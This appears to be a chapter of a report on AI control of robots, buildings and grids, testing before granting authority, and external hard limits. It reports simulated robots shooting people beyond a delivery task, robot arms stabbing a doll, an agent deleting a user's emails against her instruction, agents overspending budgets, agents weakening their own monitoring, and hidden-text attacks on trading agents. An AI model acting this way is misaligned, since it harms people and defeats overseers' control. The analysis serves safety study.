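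A restriction like this works only when the dangerous situation has a recognisable place or time. An officer can direct traffic at any junction, so a regulator can't avoid that risk by keeping the cars off one type of road. It would have to suspend the whole service or accept some risk while the company fixes the software. If the failures are rare and the fleet prevents many ordinary injuries, a short deadline for a tested fix would usually do less harm than a suspension. If the same failure returns after the fix, as it did on the freeways, the regulator has a much stronger reason to suspend the service until the company shows that the next fix works.

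## Operating robots, buildings, plants and power grids

Steering a car is one example of keeping a physical machine close to a target. Machines do this with a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with the target, and a motor, valve or switch corrects the difference. A thermostat may repeat this every few minutes, and a walking robot hundreds of times a second.

Engineers usually divide the work between two controllers. A fast inner controller makes each correction, normally with a fixed formula, and a slower one, the supervisor, sets its targets. In an office building, the supervisor might lower the target to 17°C overnight while the inner controller opens and closes the radiator valves. If the supervisor crashes at midnight, the inner controller can hold 17°C until someone fixes the supervisor, so the office may be cold when staff arrive, but the pipes won't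 freeze.

### What one step of delay does

Suppose a server room is 10°C too warm, and every minute a controller corrects 1.2 times the error it measures. It removes 12°C, which leaves the room 2°C too cold. The next correction leaves it 0.4°C too warm, and the one after that 0.08°C too cold. The room settles quickly because

new error = error − 1.2 × error = −0.2 × error.

Now suppose each measurement is one minute old:

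new error = error − 1.2 × previous error

If the room was on target until it suddenly became 10°C too warm, the errors in °C from that minute on are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1. When the room is 2°C too cold, the controller is still reacting to the previous minute's reading of 10°C too warm, so it cools the room by another 12°C. If the error is multiplied by r each minute, then r² = r − 1.2. Both solutions are complex numbers of size √1.2 ≈ 1.095, so the swings grow by about 10% a minute until the equipment reaches its limits.

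A controller can cope with delay by making smaller corrections. If its readings are d steps old, the error dies out only when the controller corrects less than 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)) of it at each step. For a one-step delay, that limit is the whole error. If a robot adjusts its joints 100 times a second and a language model takes one second to reply, the readings are 100 steps old. The model can then safely correct only about 1.6% of the error at each step, which is probably too little to stop a fall.

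Inconsistency can do the same damage without any delay. Suppose a controller randomly corrects by either 0.1 or 2.3 times the error, with equal probability. The average correction is still 1.2 times the error, but over many steps the error grows by about 8% per step. Language models often give different answers to the same input because their developers build in some randomness. An engineer can prove in advance that a controller using a fixed formula will settle, but has no comparable proof for a language model.

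### Where AI sits in the loop

For these reasons, language models mostly supervise the machine or work further away from it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, describes typical and possible uses of AI at each level of an industrial site. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

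| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, motors and valves | Supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Automatic regulation of one process | Small trained models detect unusual readings or balance loads |
| Local supervision | Operators' screens and control of one production line | Models warn of early equipment faults |
| Site supervision | Records and support for the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
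| Business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents work with exported data |

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division that is common in robots, in which a language model plans what to do and a second model uses camera images to move the joints. The robot maker Figure shortened the delay by using a planner far smaller than the best language models.

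The division between planning and control is becoming less strict as models improve. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the AI data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot from camera images. Astra chose the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test. Restricting a model to planning can therefore deprive it of information it needs. But Toloka had to adjust the set-up for Astra's slow replies, and each attempt cost about $5.

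### Cooling data centres

Cooling suits an AI supervisor because buildings change temperature slowly. Google's AI lab DeepMind first built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, and in 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient combination that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the settings before applying them, and staff could take back control at any time. Google reported an average energy saving of about 30%.

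DeepMind later tested a similar system with the building-equipment company Trane. In 2022 it reported that the system had cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live trials at two other sites. The saving depends partly on how well the old controls worked, so a building's owner can't assume they will save as much as Google did.

A false sensor reading could make such a system look better than it is. Suppose a server hall has a target of 24°C, and its thermometer reads a further 0.1°C too low each month. The controller keeps the reading at 24°C, so after two years the hall is actually at 26.4°C. The energy bill has fallen because the system is cooling the hall less, and the temperature log still shows 24°C, so a manager could conclude that the system has become more efficient.

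A model can also drift, or lose accuracy, even with perfect sensors. CISA warns that this may happen when the model's data no longer resemble its training data, for example after a change in a production process. If a data centre installs servers that produce twice as much heat, a model that learned from the old ones may respond too late. Operators could detect this by comparing the model's predictions with what happened each week, but not by adding a second thermometer. CISA also recommends setting a threshold in advance at which the site returns to ordinary automation.

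### Robots that can't pass the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in physical settings, built Butter-Bench to measure how well language models plan for a robot. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and no arms, so the model mainly controlled where it went and what it did there. Sharrock and colleagues gave six models from 2025 or earlier five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people did the same tasks by operating the robot remotely.

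| Task | Average of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several short stages | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

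The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of attempts overall, compared with 95% for people. Models often chose points in a straight line towards the goal, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on the route-planning task, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift round the right corner.

The robot also went down stairs. Telling the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot made it avoid them, but didn't fix its poor vision and steering. A model once tried to warn the researchers about some stairs, moved the robot closer to take a photo and drove it off the edge. A sensor that stops the wheels at a drop would have prevented this, but a list of forbidden actions wouldn't have, because the model was already trying to avoid the danger.

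These models are now old, and newer ones have caught up with people on at least one related skill. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests how well models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, on a scale where random answers score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586. This suggests that current models would navigate better on Butter-Bench, but *Blueprint-Bench 2* doesn't test whether they would wait for someone to take the butter.

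Robots are also improving quickly at physical tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of robot tests. In August 2025, the best available system could reliably do 17% of the tasks, meaning it succeeded in at least four out of five attempts. The best system's share was 25% by August 2026 and 43% three months later. General language models now hold the top two places in the rankings, ahead of models built for robots. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

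Progress is very uneven between tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. That leaves 21 successes in 60 attempts for Astra on the other six tasks.

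No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models. Watching the robot solve a chess puzzle could easily mislead someone into thinking it can also load a dishwasher, so a buyer needs results for the exact job, preferably from a real robot in a similar building.

### Harmful orders and misread scenes

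A robot that can do more jobs can also carry out more harmful orders. Robots that run on popular AI models are unsafe for general use, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the university's study with Carnegie Mellon and Birmingham. The study's safety tests used chatbots from December 2023.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to rate 31 harmful tasks for a robot. HuggingChat accepted 10, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Microsoft's Copilot 1. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user. They all rejected "sexual predation" by name, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

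The researchers ran each prompt once, in text, without operating a robot. They counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one harmful task. That is a reasonable standard for a robot that takes orders from strangers, but a poor way to compare models, because a model that accepted one harmful task got the same result as a model that accepted ten. Asking the chatbots whether each task was acceptable, as well as how difficult it was, roughly halved the dangerous answers. Azeem and colleagues therefore provide a useful list of failures to test for, but their percentages are weak evidence about current models.

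In a newer test with real robot arms, three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, explicitly refused only 22 times in 300 trials of five dangerous tasks, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials had only two refusals. The systems carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time, according to Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*. An owner therefore can't count on a refusal to stop a dangerous movement, although a model that agrees to stab a doll might refuse to stab a person.

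Robots can also do harm without a harmful order. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read descriptions of the situations, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so failures would probably be far rarer in a real household.

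Training a model to refuse more bad orders wouldn't solve this problem, because the model may know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognise that the robot is holding one. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* reports a similar argument from University of Pennsylvania researchers, who say that robots need several layers of protection because they respond to many more kinds of input than chatbots do.

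Sometimes a model interprets a scene correctly but exceeds its authority. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated armed robot and told them only to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. The second shooting also went beyond the owner's request for a delivery, though some people might defend it.

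Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. But a model that shot someone in 10% of runs would still have about a 4% chance of shooting no one in 30 runs, so it is safer not to put a gun on the delivery robot. All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, and the tests injured no one.

### Safety decisions in plants and grids

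At a chemical plant or power station, one wrong action can injure many people. CISA says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators false information that looks plausible.

The guidance allows AI in less dangerous roles, such as predicting when a generator will need repairs, but false alarms can still overwhelm staff. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail in the next month. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 will produce about 50 false alarms. About 85% of its warnings will be wrong, and engineers may start to ignore them all. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

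CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Human approval suits decisions that can wait, such as a maintenance schedule or a new temperature target, but it is too slow for a valve that has to close within a second. CISA itself warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Ordinary automation therefore has to handle fast safety actions and run the backup controllers that take over from a faulty AI system.

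Operators may also become worse at running the plant by hand if AI does it every day. CISA suggests training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. These checks also protect against sensor drift, because a machine that sounds wrong may be faulty even if its temperature reading is normal.

The guidance is voluntary and a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then. Better models may invent fewer facts, which weakens one of CISA's reasons. But models that take seconds to reply are still too slow for many safety functions, and it is still hard to explain their decisions to an inspector or certify them to the standard required of safety equipment. The advice against letting language models make safety decisions still seems right, but the case for using them to support operators is stronger than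 it was.

### Forecasts of an AI blackout

A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously. If it can't, operators may disconnect some customers to prevent a wider collapse (load shedding). The consulting firm Gartner predicts that a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, according to IT Brief's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026). In Gartner's example, a model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions.

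This is a forecast, and IT Brief reports neither a probability nor an actual case, but the mechanism is plausible. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If an engineer means to allow load shedding when the frequency is 1 hertz too low but types 0.1, the system could cut power to customers after a modest dip. A fixed rule with this typing error would do the same, but an engineer could find the error by reading the rule. A bad setting may be harder to trace through a complex model, which is Gartner's main concern.

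In August 2003, a failure in non-AI software contributed to a blackout that cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. The alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and operators didn't notice for more than an hour. As a result, they missed signs that power lines were failing. An AI system that only summarised alarms could also keep operators from noticing a problem if it omitted the important alarm, even if it couldn't disconnect anything.

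Grid simulations let researchers study such failures safely. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which software tries to keep a simulated grid working by rerouting power, usually in five-minute steps. A good result in simulation is not enough to justify giving software control of a real grid, because the simulation may leave out a faulty sensor or mistyped setting that would cause a failure. Before giving an AI system control, an operator could connect it to live data without letting it act, and record every time it would have disconnected customers. If it would have done so on an ordinary day, the operator has found a fault without cutting off anyone's power.

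## Testing a system before giving it authority

Connecting an AI system to live data without letting it act is one of several tests an owner can run before handing over a decision. It makes sense to do them in this order:

1. List the ways the system could cause serious harm.
2. Test it on past data.
3. Test it under stress, with false inputs and rare conditions.
4. Run it in parallel with the current decision-maker, without authority.
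5. Release it in stages, starting with cases where mistakes are small or reversible.

The list of hazards comes first because the owner needs it to know what to look for in the other tests. The owner should set the pass marks before seeing any results, since they may be tempted to lower them for a system that has nearly passed.

### Listing the hazards

Older methods of hazard analysis work best when accidents come from broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI system can work exactly as trained and still create a hazard. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. The method has four steps, shown here with an example from Thomas (2024),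 in *STPA Introduction*, of a spacecraft that uses thrusters to slow its landing:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a crashed lander, and the hazard is falling too fast.
2. Draw the control structure. A computer commands the thrusters, and sensors in the legs report touchdown. The computer uses those reports to keep a record of whether the lander is in the air or on the ground.
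3. Find the unsafe commands. A controller can omit a command it should give, give one it shouldn't, give it too early or too late, or keep it going for the wrong length of time. In this case, switching off the thrusters is unsafe while the lander is in the air.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could happen. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors report a touchdown, the computer records that the lander is on the ground, and it switches off the thrusters in mid-air.

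No part breaks in this accident. The analysis suggests a design change, such as ignoring touchdown signals above a certain height, and a test that sends a false touchdown signal during a simulated descent. The Lobstar Wilde bot made the same kind of mistake when it acted on a wrong record of what it owned and gave away all its tokens.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each accident is, and analysts can still overlook a scenario. Barrett and colleagues' guide to AI hazards doesn't fully cover systems with several AI agents, so it would be less useful for predicting a crash caused by many agents selling at once.

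### Why past data flatter an AI system

A backtest runs a trading strategy on historical data to see how much it would have earned. Language models have an unfair advantage in this test because their training data may include what happened next. For example, a model asked to trade as if it were February 2020 may have been trained on articles about the pandemic market crash that followed.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured how much worse agents do without this advantage. They tested five trading agents over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The agents were built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50–72% lower in 2024, and their Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) were 51–62% lower.

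Luck could explain part of this fall, because the periods were short and all five agents used the same model. But Li and colleagues also altered key inputs, such as news and prices, and found that 69–82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Agents that were analysing the inputs would probably have changed their predictions more often.

Other research suggests that some of the skill is real. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a model trained only on text available at the time of each forecast. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction, which implies that at least 54–62% of their apparent skill was real. In another study the survey covers, hiding company names improved a model's returns, because its general knowledge of the companies had distracted it more than its memory had helped. An owner therefore can't correct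 a backtest by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### Checking what the model remembers

Developers often try to prevent this problem by trusting the model's stated cutoff date, asking it what it knows, or telling it to answer as if today were a past date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards with 2,226 facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

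On the questions designed to rule out easy guesses, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, compared with about 27% by chance. It labeled only 38% of the facts as known, and was right about 61% of those it labeled as unknown. Telling it to answer as of a past date reduced the share it labeled as known from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy, so the instruction made remembered answers look like forecasts.

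A model's stated cutoff date can be wrong in either direction. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. This error is fairly harmless because it only leads a tester to discard usable data. The opposite error is worse, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff. The safest solution is to test only on events after the model's release, without updating the model or giving it access to later information.

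*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether models use hindsight when forecasting by giving them real economic data labelled with the wrong date. If the label "September 2008" makes a model's forecasts more pessimistic even when the data come from another year, the model is using its memory of the financial crisis. All six 2026 models tested showed this effect. A full set of tests cost $19–30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so price gives a firm little reason to skip it.

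As another check, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a portfolio entirely from the model's memory of past returns. If the AI strategy earns no more than this portfolio, the strategy's profits are not evidence that the model can forecast.

### The best of a hundred bad strategies

Backtests can also mislead without any memorisation, because developers try many strategies and report the best one. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its measured ratio over T years varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Over five years, that is about 0.45. If a developer tries 100 independent strategies with no skill, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

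2.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.1

A Sharpe ratio of 1.1 over five years would impress many investors, but a developer who tests enough strategies can find one that reaches it by chance. This is less likely if the strategies are similar, though every rewritten prompt still counts as another attempt. Developers should record how many versions they tried, set aside a period of data that they never use during development, and test the final version on it once.

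The choice of companies can also make a strategy look better than it is. A test on today's largest companies leaves out companies that have since failed. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study in which much of the extra profit from language models disappeared after researchers controlled for this omission and for knowledge of the future.

### How many years, and how many miles

A month-long trading contest is far too short to separate skill from luck. The time needed depends on S, an agent's average yearly lead over a suitable benchmark divided by the yearly volatility of that lead. To pass the usual threshold of 95% confidence, the number of years needed is

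T = (1.96 / S)²

To show at the 5% significance level that a trading agent's returns are not just luck, a test has to run for about (1.96/S)² years. S is the agent's Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For S = 0.5, which would be a good result for a professional investor, the test takes about 15 years. An agent with that much skill still has only a 50% chance of passing, because it may be unlucky during the test. Raising the chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which lengthens the test to about 31 years. If the agent is the best of 100 that the developer tried, a standard correction replaces 1.96 with about 3.5, and the test takes about 49 years even for a 50% chance of passing.

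| S | Years to reach the threshold | Years for an 80% chance of passing | Years if it is the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 125 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 48 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These long waits make the clean test on events after a model's release hard to use.

When failures are rare, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is about e^(−rn), where r is the true failure rate. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

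For a driverless car, n is the number of miles driven without a death. Showing that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would take 3/1.2 × 100 million = 250 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At 1.10, the requirement rises to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an early estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months.

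A company with 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need about 55 years to reach 273 million miles. If one person died in that time, the required distance would rise to about 430 million miles. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to 273 million, but that figure applies only if nobody died and the car's software stayed the same throughout.

No company can therefore prove that a new car causes fewer deaths before putting it on the road. It can measure injuries much sooner because they are more common, but injury rates are an imperfect guide to death rates.

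### Testing under stress

An owner needs much less time to find out whether a trading agent breaks its rules than to find out whether it has skill. If the agent places 3,000 orders without exceeding its limits, the owner can be 95% confident that it would exceed them on less than 0.1% of orders in similar conditions. A busy agent could place that many orders in a few weeks.

This supports the argument in *Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that researchers should judge financial agents by their risks before their performance. The paper argues that accuracy and returns give an "illusion of reliability" because they don't measure how an agent handles invented facts, outdated data or malicious instructions. Its audit of six agents on three tasks found weaknesses that standard tests had missed.

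Chen and colleagues propose testing the model, the workflow around it and the wider system. For example, a tester could check whether the model invents a company's earnings, whether the workflow passes on yesterday's price, and whether many copies of the agent sell at once. They also want researchers to publish their stress scenarios so others can use them.

An agent judged by risk can score well by doing nothing, since it can't break a trading limit if it never trades. A better method is to use risk tests to reject dangerous agents, then compare the rest with a simple alternative such as an index fund.

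Small changes to an agent's inputs can do a lot of damage. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which researchers used hidden text and look-alike letters to alter headlines on a single day. This lowered annual returns by an average of 3.7 percentage points and by as much as 17.7. In another test, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 27% changed its trade.

Stress tests should use new scenarios, because models can recognise famous hoaxes. Simulated economies can provide some, if the simulated people behave realistically.

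### Running in parallel

In a parallel run, the model can't have memorised the outcomes because they haven't happened yet. The most useful cases to review are those where the system and the current decision-maker disagree. Suppose an AI system and a loan officer disagree on 30 of 1,000 applications. An expert can review those 30 without knowing who gave which answer, and may find that the system was right more often. The expert should also review some of the cases where they agreed, because both could have made the same mistake.

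A parallel run can't show how markets or people would react to the system's decisions, because those decisions aren't carried out. A trading agent that only records its orders doesn't move the price, and pedestrians don't react to a turn that a car plans but doesn't make. A parallel run also hides compounding errors. If the system would have bought shares on Monday but the person didn't, the system starts Tuesday with the person's portfolio instead of the one it would have had.

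### Releasing in stages: Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. These limits should usually keep mistakes minor.

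ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

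ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly rather than monthly samples in the third stage. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively.

The agreement target screens out poor systems reasonably well. If doctors would agree with only 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% target in the first 100 cases. If they would agree with 96%, the rate the company says it has already achieved, the chance would be about 79%.

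Meeting the rule against serious adverse events is much weaker evidence of safety. If 100 patients have no such event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where serious harm is unlikely, but not for a drug that can kill. The third stage could also miss a wrong diagnosis that causes no side effect, because the case has only a 10% chance of being sampled.

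Utah sets stricter targets for Legion, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. This makes sense because a mistake with these drugs could do more harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which they review before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

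Some critics object to any reduction in human review. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions.

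The critics are right that a few hundred good decisions can't justify ending review. But if a doctor has to approve every prescription forever, patients gain less from the faster and cheaper service. A reasonable compromise would be for doctors to review a sample of prescriptions, with larger samples for riskier drugs, and to return to full review after a serious error.

### When the system or the world changes

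A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, and the owner may not know when the system changes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns that AI companies update the models they host, so a bank may be using a different model from the one it tested. The same model can also behave differently after a technical change. Jia found that changing a model's numerical precision made its measured hindsight unstable.

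An owner should keep the same model version where possible and repeat the most important tests after every change. US banks have little official guidance on this. In April 2026, regulators replaced their main guidance on testing models, but the new version doesn't cover generative AI or agents.

The 3/n rule also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A trading agent that placed 3,000 orders without a mistake in a calm market may still fail in a crash, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Most of the simulated finance chiefs similarly failed in a downturn.

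An agent's success can change the conditions it was tested under. If hundreds of funds adopt an agent that one fund tested alone, their combined orders may move prices in ways the test didn't show. People can also learn to exploit an agent once it has real money. A seller who discovers that the agent always raises its offer after two refusals will refuse twice. Tests before release can't include sellers who have already learned this from dealing with the agent.

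Owners can prepare for some of these changes by deciding in advance when a system should lose authority. A fund might return its agent to a parallel run whenever the model changes or the market becomes more volatile than it was in any test. It should set these conditions before launch, because managers may be reluctant to suspend an agent that is making money.

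## Limits and emergency stops outside the model

Tests can't cover every condition an AI system will meet, so its owner also needs a way to limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. One way is a hard limit, a bound on the system's actions that ordinary software or hardware enforces and the AI model can't change. It blocks a forbidden action whatever the cause, whether bad data, a forgotten instruction or manipulation by a stranger.

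### Why an instruction is weaker

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began emptying her inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was using. According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the inbox was too large for the model to hold in one conversation, so the software replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that left out her instruction.

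Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated this accident with an open model in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). The agent deleted nothing before the software summarised the conversation, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary still left 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions, so the missing instruction wasn't the only cause. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately raised this to over 90%, which is still too low for an instruction that protects someone's savings. Removing the agent's permission to delete email would prevent these deletions even if the summary left out the instruction.

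Agents also overspend when they know their budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks that required paid tools. Even when given running reports of their spending, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 12.4%. When software enforced the budget, neither model exceeded it. With the best enforcement method, which also planned ahead, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 30.9% to 63.8%, though it took nearly twice as long. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for tasks that went over budget. Both models are small and no longer current, and stronger ones may overspend less often.

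Developers still rely on the model to enforce many limits. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined real agent programs and found that 67% of the constraints at the prompt stage were only requests that no code checked. These included 268 constraints that code could easily have checked, such as the maximum length of a list. Some agents have also weakened their own monitoring, so the code that enforces a limit should run somewhere the agent has no permission to edit.

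### Limits on money and trades

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Total loss, if the agent can't borrow | The agent loses everything in the account |
| Order-size cap | Damage from one wrong order | The agent places thousands of small wrong orders |
| Position cap | Loss from one holding | Several holdings fall together |
| Loss limit | New trades after a bad run | Existing holdings keep falling |
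| Stop-loss | Loss from one holding, if buyers are available | The price jumps past the selling point |

Suppose an account holds $20,000 of one company's shares, with a stop-loss that sells them if they fall by 10%, so the owner expects to lose at most $2,000. Overnight the company announces bad news, and the shares open 25% lower. Nobody was buying at 10% below the old price, so the stop-loss sells at 25% below it and the owner loses $5,000.

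A cap of 20% of the account in any one stock limits this loss to 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the account. If the agent had put the whole account in the stock, the same fall would have cost $25,000, even with the stop-loss. The cap works because it applies before the price moves. An owner can set the cap by dividing the loss they can bear by the worst fall they think plausible. Someone who can bear losing 5% of the account and fears a 50% fall would cap each stock at 10%.

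South Korean shares fell almost this abruptly on 6 November 2026, after a rout in US technology shares overnight. The exchange stopped trading about three minutes after the opening, with the chipmaker SK hynix down 11.71%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). An investor with a 10% stop-loss who hadn't sold before the halt had to wait 20 minutes. Samsung Electronics was down 9.98% by then, so someone who owned several chipmakers would have needed a cap on the whole industry as well as one on each company.

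The timing of a spending check matters as much as the amount of the limit. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a spending cap that records the cost of each request to a model only afterwards, so it can block only the next one. If an agent has spent $90 of a $100 budget and its next request costs $40, the cap lets it spend $130.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

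Checking too late nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 involved ordinary software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the missed server, the switch turned that old function back on. The function used to stop sending orders when a customer's request was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count it relied on. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another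 $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. Staff were supposed to notice problems on a monitoring screen, but it didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

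The SEC's market-access rule already required better controls. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market, such as those that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

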